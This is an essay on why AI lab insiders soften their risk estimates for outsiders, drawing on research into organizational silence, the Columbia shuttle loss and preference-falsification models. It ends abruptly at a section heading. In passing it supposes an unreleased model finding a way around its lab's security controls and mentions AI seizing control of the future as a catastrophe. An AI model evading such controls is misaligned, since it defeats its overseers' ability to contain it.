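# Why AI insiders soften what they tell outsiders, and what this does to collective foresight

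## What it means for an insider to soften a belief

AI insiders, the people who build advanced AI systems or test them before release, know things about those systems that everyone else has to learn from these insiders. An insider softens a belief when they tell an audience something milder than they believe because of how that audience, or their employer, would react. This is still softening if the belief is mistaken. Scholars have studied similar behavior for decades in ordinary firms and under authoritarian governments. They call it organizational silence when people in an organization widely withhold their concerns, and preference falsification when people state views they do not hold because of social pressure. Legislators and voters are now forming opinions about AI without having seen its newest versions.

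Suppose Ruth, a researcher at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable general AI models), puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. By catastrophe she means that before 2045, AI kills most people or permanently takes control of the future away from them. She gives a colleague the number over lunch. On a podcast the next week, she speaks of "serious risks." A month later, in a ten-minute meeting with a legislator, she mentions only the danger that someone could use a chatbot to help make a biological weapon. Ruth has not lied to anyone, but her three audiences have come away with quite different ideas of what she thinks.

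### Four forms of softening

On the podcast Ruth used vaguer wording. "Serious risks" fits a 2 percent chance about as well as a 20 percent one, and the listener can't tell which she meant. Intelligence analysts had this problem in 1951, when the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds he meant by the phrase. Kent had about 65 percent in mind. He then asked the members of the Board of National Estimates, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent, according to an account reproduced in *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018). A survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" and some equivalents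 mean, but much disagreement about other expressions.

Nobody in that story was softening anything, which complicates the charge that Ruth was. A vague phrase does not always make a belief sound milder. A podcast listener who takes "serious risks" to mean 60 percent is more alarmed than Ruth is. Her wording counts as softening only if she chose it because she expected most people to think it meant less than 20 percent, and to take it better.

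Ruth does worry about biological weapons, but she mentioned them to the legislator in place of a larger worry. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner where something similar seems to have happened. He urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought, but the most they could manage was something like a warning that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger fear, that self-improving AI systems could wipe out humanity and that the process could start in as little as three years.

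Ruth could also have said nothing. Silence softens a belief when the audience expects her to speak up if she is worried. Suppose she is in a briefing where a company spokesman assures officials that the lab has the risks under control. If she does not object, the officials will probably assume she agrees. Not mentioning catastrophe at a cousin's wedding doesn't soften her belief, because no guest there would conclude anything from her silence. Silence is the hardest form of softening for an outsider to detect, because it leaves no statement to check.

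Last, she could have stated a view she does not hold, for instance by telling the podcast host that talk of catastrophe is science fiction. This is the only form of softening that requires her to say something she thinks is untrue. It is called knowledge falsification when the view is about facts rather than wishes or tastes.

The other forms work because of what listeners assume. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation assume they are getting enough information, and that it is truthful, relevant and clear. The legislator assumes that an AI researcher with ten minutes to spare will use them to describe the worst thing she knows of, so a true sentence about bioweapons leaves a false impression of her priorities. A calm and friendly voice doesn't soften Ruth's belief if she still says "20 percent." In MIRI's essay, Soares likewise uses "cowardice" to refer to the content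 of a warning, not the speaker's demeanor.

### What only looks like softening

If Ruth knows that an unreleased model found a way around her lab's security controls, she can legitimately keep the details secret because they would help attackers. Soares also writes that he is not at liberty to share all the details of such dinners. But confidentiality usually covers evidence, not the conclusion someone draws from it. Ruth can withhold the test result and still tell the legislator "20 percent." If she cites confidentiality as a reason to give no opinion, outsiders may fairly wonder whether it is the real reason, though some contracts do forbid sharing opinions.

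Some people have no number to withhold because they haven't settled on one. In a September 2026 post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" but wrote that he did not know his probabilities on literal extinction. Leaving out a figure he didn't have hardly counts as softening. People who do give figures may mean them loosely. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a "p(doom)" of 10 percent (the speaker's probability of an AI catastrophe) can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If Ruth's 20 percent was a lunchtime guess of that kind, "serious risks" might describe her state of mind better than the number does.

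A real change of mind can also look like softening when someone compares two statements and ignores their dates. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes a September 2026 post by Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI. Clark wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, and that he was honestly not sure. A reader who found a more cheerful remark of his from 2025 could conclude that he had been hiding his fears then, but if we take him at his word, he did not have them yet.

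Insiders also disagree with one another. Outside the labs, opinions range about as widely as they could. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who thinks it is effectively zero. People closer to the work differ as well. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with specialists in making AI safe, found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewers had expected. It also notes that many opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs. If an outsider overhears one worried employee and then reads a calm interview with another, the difference is not evidence that either person is holding back.

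*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, without naming them in the results. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical than the frontier-lab researchers that AI improving AI would lead to explosive growth. Anonymity removes much of the reason to soften, so this disagreement is probably sincere. However, the sample is small. The interviewers invited 182 people, and those who accepted may not resemble those who did not.

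Executives and staff at the same company can also disagree about risk. In November 2026, several frontier-lab employees told the Axios reporter Madison Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). If they are right, a mild statement from one of those executives is sincere, because the executive is not very worried. The public might still get a more optimistic view than most of the staff hold, even though no one has softened a belief.

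The opposite of softening is exaggeration for gain, which means telling an audience something more alarming or more impressive than one believes in order to benefit from the reaction. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, gives a commercial reason to be suspicious of AI warnings. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a technology that could end civilization must be powerful enough to be worth buying, so a warning can also be an advertisement. That seems right, but it shows only that insiders have a motive to exaggerate, not that they say more than they believe. Serazio allows that the selling may be unintentional, and a sincere warning that happens to help a stock offering is not an exaggeration.

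The motive also varies from speaker to speaker. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested and no longer stood to profit from a higher valuation. People can gain things other than money, though. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon's fears are heartfelt but that his announcement was part of an organized media campaign. Even if Goertzel is right about the campaign, Coxon could still believe everything he said.

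### What anyone must show to establish softening

A critic who says Ruth softened her belief has to show what she privately believes, that her public statement differs from it in a known direction, and that she made the change because of the reaction she expected.

An insider's private belief is harder to establish than it seems. One remark at lunch is weak evidence, and people may adjust what they say to colleagues too. In a group where everyone quotes high numbers, a researcher might raise hers to fit in, and then what she said on the podcast would be closer to her real belief than what she said at lunch. The same doubt applies to the elected official at Soares's dinner. People have told Soares that such officials are probably saying what they know their supporters want to hear.

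The two statements being compared must be about the same thing, and the figures people quote often are not. The deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly," which includes outcomes that people would survive. If Ruth had told her colleague 20 percent for catastrophe by 2045 and a reporter 5 percent for extinction by 2035, both could be exactly what she thinks. The critic must also show that the statement to outsiders was milder, and as Kent found with "serious possibility," that requires knowing roughly what listeners take a phrase to mean.

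The evidence for why an insider spoke as she did is usually the weakest part of the case that she softened a belief. Ruth might have talked to the legislator about bioweapons because she feared sounding like a crank or angering her employer, which would be softening. But she might also have done it because the legislator sits on a public health committee and had a biosecurity bill to vote on that week. A critic needs to know whether she would have said "20 percent" if she had expected the legislator to take it calmly and her employer not to mind. Her own later account would help answer that, as would a memo telling staff which words to avoid.

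By this standard, Soares's account of the dinner is only suggestive, because he does not report what the other guests believed in private or why they chose the example they did.

### Insiders and outsiders

An insider is someone whose work gives them access to unpublished facts about AI systems or plans. Lab staff and executives are the clearest examples. People who recently left a lab also count, although what they know soon goes out of date. So do outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, if a lab gives them access to unpublished material. Everyone who must rely on what these people say is an outsider, including the public, journalists, legislators, officials, and most forecasters, who try to put dates and probabilities on what AI will do. The distinction depends on access rather than expertise, so a distinguished professor of computer science may be an outsider. People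 also move between the two groups, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast.

Access matters a good deal because lab staff, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, work with unreleased models weeks before the public does and see early training data on future ones months in advance. This lead may grow, since 17 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

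Outsiders can soften too, though they have less to hide. MIRI's essay mentions members of Congress who privately praised a forthcoming book on extinction from AI but would not yet endorse it publicly. When officials do this, insiders misjudge how they would receive a blunt warning, and may become more cautious themselves.

By late 2026, AI insiders were willing to voice alarm, and more than two dozen sources had told Mills about fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI that the newest internal models were too dangerous to release. People still disputed whether the public was hearing a muted, accurate, or inflated version of what insiders believed. Coxon claimed it was muted. He said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear elsewhere, but he named none of them.

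### Collective foresight

Softening matters because of its effect on collective foresight, which is how well a society's shared expectations, and the decisions based on them, anticipate what happens. This differs from the foresight of the best-informed people. A lab's staff could foresee a danger very accurately while legislators prepared for something else. Collective foresight also falls short when the public expects the right thing but no budget or law reflects that expectation.

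Ruth's legislator goes home and drafts a bill that makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. The bill may be good, but he chose it over other uses of his time believing that he had heard an expert's main concern, and he had not. Whether that choice was a mistake depends on whether Ruth's belief is well founded, and one outcome will not settle that. She put the chance of reaching 2045 without a catastrophe at 80 percent, so that outcome would not prove her wrong. Observers can judge a society's foresight only over many smaller questions, such as when AI systems became able to do a certain job, or whether a safeguard was in place before people needed it.

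Softening does not have to make foresight worse. If insiders are too gloomy, perhaps because they spend their days among other gloomy people, a softened warning could leave the public closer to the truth than a frank one would. But that would be luck, because the legislator does not know that Ruth softened anything and cannot correct for it.

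## Why employees keep bad news to themselves

Most research on why people withhold bad news is about employees and their bosses. Ruth's podcast host and legislator were outsiders, so her case is similar to the ones studied but not quite the same. Still, a frontier lab is in many respects a workplace like any other, and researchers have studied silence in workplaces since the mid-20th century.

### How a whole organization goes quiet

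In 2000 Morrison and Milliken, two management professors at New York University, proposed a theory of why most of a firm's employees might say nothing about a problem that nearly all of them can see. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of their paper, traces the silence to top managers. Managers, like most people, find criticism threatening, and they tend to ignore it, call it inaccurate or attack whoever made it. Criticism from subordinates threatens them more, because it seems less legitimate than criticism from above and more of a challenge to their authority. Many managers also believe, though they rarely say so, that employees are selfish and untrustworthy, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization.

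Managers who think this way make decisions among themselves, seldom survey their staff, and leave few channels for complaints to reach them. If someone objects to a planned change, they assume that person feels personally threatened by it or has misunderstood it. When they do want feedback, they ask people who probably agree with them. Employees who feel shut out become less committed and less trusting, so the managers' low opinion of them partly comes true.

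Employees then work out together how risky it is to speak up. Suppose someone criticizes a policy and soon afterward misses a promotion he expected. His colleagues may decide that he was passed over because of the criticism, and as the story spreads, people come to treat it as fact that the firm punishes critics. Morrison and Milliken think employees often overestimate how dangerous or futile it is to speak up. They also think that employees who talk to one another a lot will share this belief more firmly, so a close-knit staff can be less willing to speak up. Managers, who hear no objections, may mistake the silence for agreement.

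If the theory is right, employees who have learned to distrust their managers may keep filtering what they say even after those managers come to want honest criticism and ask for it. A chief executive's invitation to speak freely is therefore weak evidence that people at the company are doing so.

### What employees hold back

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full-time in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. That is a low bar, since they had been in their jobs for four years on average, and most workers could probably think of one such occasion in that time. It is more telling that only about half felt generally comfortable raising problems with those above them, and that almost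 a quarter said outright that they did not.

Of the 40 employees, 15 said they had kept quiet about a colleague or boss being bad at the job, which was the most common topic. Fourteen had kept quiet about problems with how the organization worked or ideas for improving it, 11 about pay, and eight about something unethical or unfair. A man at a nonprofit said that when staff see holes in its research, "we generally don't say anything" to the project directors.

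Many of their reasons were social. Thirty percent feared being seen as a troublemaker, a complainer or a tattletale, and 27.5 percent feared damaging a relationship. A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing. Another reason, mentioned by 22.5 percent, was punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20 percent didn't want to upset or embarrass someone. In a sample this small, the gap between 30 and 22.5 percent is three people, so the ranking means little. Still, fear of dismissal clearly wasn't the only reason. One woman at a consulting firm worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family."

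Milliken and her coauthors speculate about how being labeled a troublemaker harms an employee. Once colleagues see someone that way, they hear even innocent questions as attempts to cause trouble. They leave that person out of discussions and stop cooperating, which hurts the person's work and eventually their career. If they are right, employees can stay silent even at a company that threatens no one, and a law against firing critics would remove only one of their reasons for silence.

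Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt unable to raise it. These employees didn't tell the boss even though they believed that their colleagues agreed with them. Their silence differs from pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly think that most others disagree with them.

People are generally reluctant to pass on bad news, even to someone who isn't their boss. In 1970 the psychologists Rosen and Tesser published experiments on this reluctance, which they called the mum effect. Milliken and colleagues, summarizing this line of research, write that people find it uncomfortable to deliver bad news. Hierarchy seems to make the reluctance worse. Several studies from the 1960s and 1970s found that subordinates played down bad news when they reported upward. Those who most wanted promotion, or least trusted their supervisor, may have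 done it most, though the findings conflict.

### The demand for proof

So far it may sound as though employees weigh the risks of speaking and then decide against it. Often they may not weigh anything. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, argue that people take for granted certain rules about when speaking up at work is risky or improper. They began by interviewing employees of a large corporation, and found such rules behind a reluctance to make even suggestions that would help the company. A survey then examined whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. In two further studies they developed questionnaires to measure five of the rules, and found that people's answers helped to predict their silence even after taking other known causes into account. The rules are roughly these:

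- Assume that the boss identifies with the way things are done now and will take criticism of it personally.
- Don't speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

People can usually describe these beliefs if asked, but they don't notice how much the beliefs affect what they do, according to Knoll, Neves and colleagues in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. This would explain why some employees stay silent even under a boss who wants to hear from them. Detert and Edmondson think people learn these beliefs early in life, from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll's team suspects that workplaces teach them as well. In a survey of 696 employees at 67 organizations, the team found that members of the same team or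 organization tended to hold similar beliefs, and that these shared beliefs helped explain their motives for silence even after accounting for how open their managers were.

The rule about solid data is usually sensible, and it probably spares managers many poorly supported complaints. An engineer who thinks a pump fails too often can count the failures and come back next month. But someone who warns of an unprecedented event has no failures to count, and may not have enough evidence to satisfy the rule until the accident happens. Meanwhile, anyone who wants to reassure the boss can point to a clean record, which looks like solid data even when it is weak evidence. Asking for a solution doesn't help either, because people rarely have a tested fix for a problem that hasn't happened yet. Employees who follow this rule will therefore keep unfamiliar problems to themselves, even while they report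 familiar ones.

Ruth can't derive her 20 percent estimate from a dataset, because AI has never caused a catastrophe of the kind she has in mind. A lab can at least test whether a chatbot gives useful answers about pathogens. If she has absorbed the rule about data, she might talk to a legislator about biological weapons and leave out her estimate, without ever deciding to hide it.

### Rodney Rocha's unsent email

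About 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 500 miles per hour. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell exactly where the foam had hit or what it had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, reconstructed what happened next from emails, logs and interviews.

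Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, co-chaired the team that assessed the damage. He spoke up at first. On January 19 he emailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and got no answer. Two days later his team agreed that it needed pictures of the wing from outside NASA, and he wrote to ask his superiors in the engineering directorate whether they could "petition (beg)" for help.

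Colleagues had already passed on similar requests through other channels, and on the morning of January 22 the Defense Department started planning to take the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the group of managers in charge of the mission, cancelled the request after 90 minutes. She asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for pictures, and none knew of one, but she never asked Rocha's team. According to The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003), Ham later said that she had spent the day trying to find out who wanted the pictures. The board's timeline, however, shows that NASA had withdrawn the request by 8:30 that morning.

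Meanwhile, a manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need." When the board asked members of the team what this meant, most of them shrugged. They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they could get them only by first showing that it was bad.

After the team met that afternoon, Rocha wrote an email in which he called the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)." He warned of "potentially grave hazards" and reminded his readers of the NASA safety posters that read "If it's not safe, say so." He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. He had already raised the matter with his superior, and he would defer to management's judgment.

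The next day a woman in mission operations offered to pursue the pictures through her own channels. The board reports that Rocha said no because he thought managers would not change their minds without definitive data. But Rocha writes in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011) that a colleague did make a second attempt at his request, and that managers refused again.

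The warning then grew milder as it passed up to managers. Rocha's team considered including a slide about the pictures in its presentation but dropped the idea. On January 24, the team told a manager that its analysis had not found a threat to the flight but was highly uncertain. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris engineers had used to test their software. An hour later, the manager summarized this for Ham's group without the team's charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty," but Ham summed up his report as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission." On the night of January 23, a flight director had already written to the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry." Columbia broke apart on its way home on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. Rocha later told reporters that he regretted not speaking up, according to CBS News.

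Two of Detert and Edmondson's rules closely fit Rocha's behavior. He would not go over his bosses' heads, and, according to the board, he thought he lacked the data to try again. His own list of causes includes a pervasive attitude of "Prove it's unsafe first!", a rule against emailing senior managers, and the remark "You're not a team player," which resembles what MBA students said in the interviews.

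NASA also treated a clean record as proof of safety. It had justified flying after an earlier foam strike partly because foam had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights. But even if each flight had carried a 1 percent chance of such damage, the chance of seeing none in 112 flights would have been about one in three (0.99 to the power of 112 is about 0.32), so the record was only weak evidence against a risk that high. On January 21, Ham wrote to her own boss that the rationale "was lousy then and still is."

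Rocha's email might not have saved the crew. Ham's colleagues had told her in writing on January 22 that foam could destroy a shuttle if it hit the wrong place. In *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA had gradually come to see foam strikes as normal, and that poor communication between its layers of administration made this worse. If she is right, managers might have read the email as more fuss about a familiar problem. Rocha thinks we will probably never know whether NASA could have prevented the loss.

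He also thinks his team could have made a better case with what it had. His case study includes a short calculation from Newton's second law that puts the foam's peak force in the thousands of pounds, more than a panel on the wing's leading edge could survive. The team never did this calculation. It might have made the request for pictures much harder to refuse, though it would not have shown where the foam had hit.

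### Weaknesses in the evidence

Research on employee silence relies mostly on people's accounts of their own. Milliken and her coauthors acknowledge that their interviewees may have misremembered or tried to look good. They argue that this would lead people to report too little silence, since MBA students like to think of themselves as willing to speak up. That seems right about how often people kept quiet, but the wish to look good could also distort the reasons they gave, because "It wouldn't have made any difference" is easier to tell an interviewer than "I was scared."

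In *Speaking Up in Groups*, Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar partly avoided this problem by using two sources. They asked 253 engineers in 42 groups at a chemical company in India how safe and effective it was to speak up in their group, and had the group leaders rate how much each engineer did so. Engineers spoke up more in groups that shared the belief that it was safe and effective, regardless of how satisfied they personally were with the group. This supports Morrison and Milliken's claim that shared beliefs matter, but it can't show whether the beliefs or the behavior came first, because people in a group where everyone already speaks freely will naturally conclude that it is safe. Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes work by Morrison and two colleagues that combined a laboratory experiment with two surveys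 and found that a feeling of powerlessness plays a key role in silence.

The leaders in India could rate only what they heard. An engineer who says nothing may be hiding a serious worry, or may have nothing to say. Later researchers therefore treat voice (speaking up) and silence (deliberately withholding something) as separate behaviors. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021) reports that the two relate differently to people's sense of their own impact, their feeling of safety, and burnout.

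Rocha's case shows why the distinction matters. He sent emails, made phone calls and argued with a colleague about whether the shuttle could burn through, so he would have scored well on a measure of voice, yet he withheld his bluntest warning. Similarly, an AI researcher who posts about risk every day may still be keeping her real estimate to herself, so counting insiders' warnings doesn't measure how much they hold back.

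These studies also don't show that the silent employees were right. Milliken and her coauthors did not check whether the bosses described as incompetent really were. Some of what employees keep to themselves is mistaken, and their organizations lose little by not hearing it.

### From bosses to outsiders

Nearly all of this research concerns speech inside an organization, usually to a superior. Morrison and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold even when people talk to other members of their own work group, so applying them to what AI insiders say on podcasts or to legislators requires some care.

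The mum effect probably also applies when employees talk to outsiders, since it doesn't depend on the listener's rank. The fear of a label probably does too, although Ruth may dread being called a "crank" rather than a "tattletale." The demand for solid data might be stronger outside the lab, where listeners know less and can't see the unpublished evidence. An employee who takes a worry to a journalist breaks two of Detert and Edmondson's rules, by going over the boss's head and by embarrassing the boss in public.

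Other causes of silence should be weaker when the listener is an outsider. The legislator did not write the lab's safety plan, so he has no reason to feel hurt when Ruth criticizes it, and he can't deny her a promotion. In Morrison and Milliken's theory, silence starts with managers who don't want bad news, but a reporter may want it very much. That could tempt an insider to exaggerate, which these studies did not test for.

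It also matters whether the listener can act on what they hear. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, followed 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units did better when people took their concerns and ideas to the unit's leader, and worse when they took them to coworkers with little power to act. Perhaps people in struggling units have more to complain about to one another. Still, a colleague at lunch can't do much with Ruth's 20 percent, while the legislator, who didn't hear it, could have acted on it.

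Silence toward bosses can also mislead the public indirectly. Frontier-lab employees described executives to Axios as out of touch. If those executives do underrate the risks, one reason may be that their staff kept worries from them.

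## How people hide beliefs they think are unpopular

The economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when millions of people hide their views from a government and from one another, starting with revolutions that took everyone by surprise. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) recounts that the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy ended. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would get through the crisis, though in public he said the monarchy was about to collapse.

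Kuran argues that Iranians who disliked the Shah hid it as long as the opposition looked weak, which he calls preference falsification. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures." A public preference is what that person conveys to others. The two can differ even without a dictator. According to Roskam's *Revolutions happen when a dissident says enough is enough* (2024), the book begins with a party at the home of someone who could alter your career. A guest who dislikes the host's furniture has a good reason to praise it.

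### What a speaker weighs

In Kuran's theory, a person deciding what to say in public cares about her reputation and about her integrity, since saying what she doesn't believe is unpleasant. She may also care about the outcome, such as which policy the government adopts. Kuran's 1989 model leaves out this last motive because one citizen among millions can't change the government by what she says. She therefore takes the outcome as given and weighs only reputation against integrity.

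An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a lab's employees must either repeat the official line, that the risks are under control, or contradict it. Each employee privately rates the line from 0 (entirely right) to 1 (entirely wrong), and Ruth rates it 0.8. She gets up to 10 points for integrity, depending on how close her statement is to her view, so she earns 8 for contradicting the line and 2 for repeating it. She also gets up to 10 points for reputation, in proportion to the share of colleagues who take the same side.

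If Ruth expects no one else to contradict the line, contradicting it gives her 8 points and repeating it gives her 12, so she repeats it. If she expects 20 percent of her colleagues to contradict it, both choices give her 10. Her threshold, the share of staff who must speak before she will, is therefore 20 percent. A colleague whose view is 0.6 has a threshold of 40 percent. People who disagree more strongly speak earlier because they lose more by pretending. Kuran uses the same reasoning to explain why the Shah's most devoted supporters stuck with him longest, some of them at great risk after he had fallen.

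Now suppose the lab gives everyone who repeats the line a bonus worth 4 points. Ruth's threshold rises to 40 percent. Even an employee who thinks the line is entirely wrong now waits for 20 percent of the staff to speak out first. Every employee could move from mild doubt to complete disagreement and still repeat the line, so public opinion would not change. If the lab then dropped the bonus, the whole staff might speak out within days, and an outsider would probably think something had just alarmed them.

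Kuran thinks something like this happened in France and Iran, where revolution followed a loosening of repression. The Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians before military tribunals, apparently to head off pressure from President Carter over human rights. In Kuran's model, discontent alone does not start a revolution. He cites a study by Snyder and Tilly, which found that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 did not track discontent.

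Two of the model's assumptions fit AI insiders badly. The first is that people ignore how their words affect the outcome. Kuran could assume this because each citizen's influence was tiny, but Ruth had ten minutes alone with a legislator who was deciding what to put in a bill. She might be frank because her words could matter, or she might soften them because she thinks a milder warning will achieve more. The second is that people choose one side or the other. Anyone in between gets no reputational benefit from either side, which Kuran calls "an extreme simplification." Ruth's phrase "serious risks" was in between, and it probably pleased both her worried colleagues and her employer. So the model describes outright falsification better than vague wording.

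Kuran later extended the idea from preferences to beliefs about facts. Someone who pretends to support a policy won't be convincing if she keeps mentioning evidence that it is failing, so she has to hide what she knows as well as what she wants (knowledge falsification). Ruth's case starts with a belief about the world, her 20 percent, but stating it would reveal what she may want, such as slower development.

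Hiding beliefs can also change what people sincerely believe. In work he cites in *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argues that it distorts public discussion, which in turn distorts private preferences. If senior researchers never mention a danger in public, people who join the field later have fewer chances to learn of it, and some of them will be sincerely unworried.

### Ten worried employees

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how thresholds affect a group in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out, but a group of ten employees is enough to illustrate the idea.

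Suppose ten employees at an AI lab have the same worry about its newest model. Each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must speak before they will. One has a threshold of 0 and will speak even if nobody else has. The others have thresholds of 1, 2, and so on up to 9. The employee with threshold 0 speaks, which is enough for the one with threshold 1. Now that two people have spoken, the one with threshold 2 joins them, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

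Suppose the employee whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone equally worried whose threshold is 2. The employee with threshold 0 still speaks, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. The number of speakers falls from ten to one, although the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Granovetter's equation for this is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the number of people who have spoken by time t and F(r) is the number whose thresholds are no higher than r. The process stops when F(r) = r. In the original group, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2, and so on until F(9) is 10. In the altered group, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so the process stops after one person has spoken.

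A journalist covering both groups would probably describe the first as a staff in revolt and the second as one disgruntled employee. Granovetter says newspapers would likewise report one of his crowds as "a crowd of radicals" and the other as "a demented troublemaker" among solid citizens. The number of people who speak publicly is therefore poor evidence of how many are worried.

A person's threshold is also poor evidence of how worried that person is. Granovetter treats it as the point where the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks, and expects, for example, that teachers without tenure will wait for more colleagues to strike before they join. An employee with savings and no visa to lose may speak before a colleague who is more worried.

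Widespread public support can also mislead, because once most people have changed sides, staying silent may be riskier than joining them. In Kuran's model, a revolution can have unanimous public support even though some of its supporters privately prefer the old regime. He thinks this helps explain why revolutionary governments later persecute people who marched for them.

Real groups may be less fragile than the group of ten employees. If someone with a threshold of 9 spoke by accident in the altered group, perhaps because a private message leaked, there would be two speakers. Both employees with thresholds of 2 would then join, followed by everyone else. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds, and therefore easier to predict.

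Thresholds depend on the dissent people can see, so an employee who complains only to her manager doesn't count toward anyone else's threshold. Kuran also gives more weight to a lieutenant stationed in the capital than to a peasant in a remote region, and a lab's chief scientist might similarly embolden the staff more than several junior engineers would. A run of public warnings like the one in September 2026 could in principle happen without any change in private belief, though a real increase in worry could also produce it.

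### Other reasons for a misleading consensus

Preference falsification is an individual act. When the Shah founded a political party four years before the revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join it, though Kuran writes that many of them privately resented having to.

Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about what most other people think. In 1968, for example, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020, *Misperceived Social Norms*). Falsification often causes this mistake, but each can happen without the other. Milliken's silent employees mostly knew that others felt the same way, and people can misjudge their neighbors' views on a subject that never comes up.

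The spiral of silence develops over time. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster, proposed in the 1970s that people fear isolation and watch which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their side is losing say less, which makes it look weaker, so more of them go quiet. Suppose a street is evenly divided between two candidates, but one side puts up more signs in the first week. A few supporters of the other candidate take theirs down, others notice and do the same, and by election day the street looks unanimous. The side that falls silent may be a majority or a minority, and the process can start even when people correctly judge which side is smaller.

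In an information cascade, people copy others because they think the others know something, so nobody needs to be afraid or insincere. The economist Eric Rasmusen, reviewing Kuran's book, mentions a group in a Korean restaurant that defers to one person's judgment about the dishes (Rasmusen, 1998). If the second diner copies the first, the third sees two people choosing the same dish and has more reason to order it, though only the first may know anything about Korean food. A secret ballot would not change what the diners ordered, though it would expose the Iranians' pretense.

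Researchers at a laboratory can be sincerely calm and still give outsiders little reason to be calm. Suppose a respected researcher softens her estimate in a talk, and ten junior colleagues believe the softened version because she knows more than they do. An anonymous survey would then find ten people who are calm and one who is pretending. The ten colleagues' agreement would add little evidence to her original statement, which she did not believe.

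Alarm can spread in these ways as easily as reassurance. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a claim about a risk becomes more plausible to people the more often they hear it, which leads more of them to repeat it. Some people base their beliefs on what others appear to believe, and some distort what they say to stay socially acceptable. Activists try to start such cascades, which Kuran and Sunstein think are sometimes good for society and sometimes harmful.

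### What Saudi men thought other men believed

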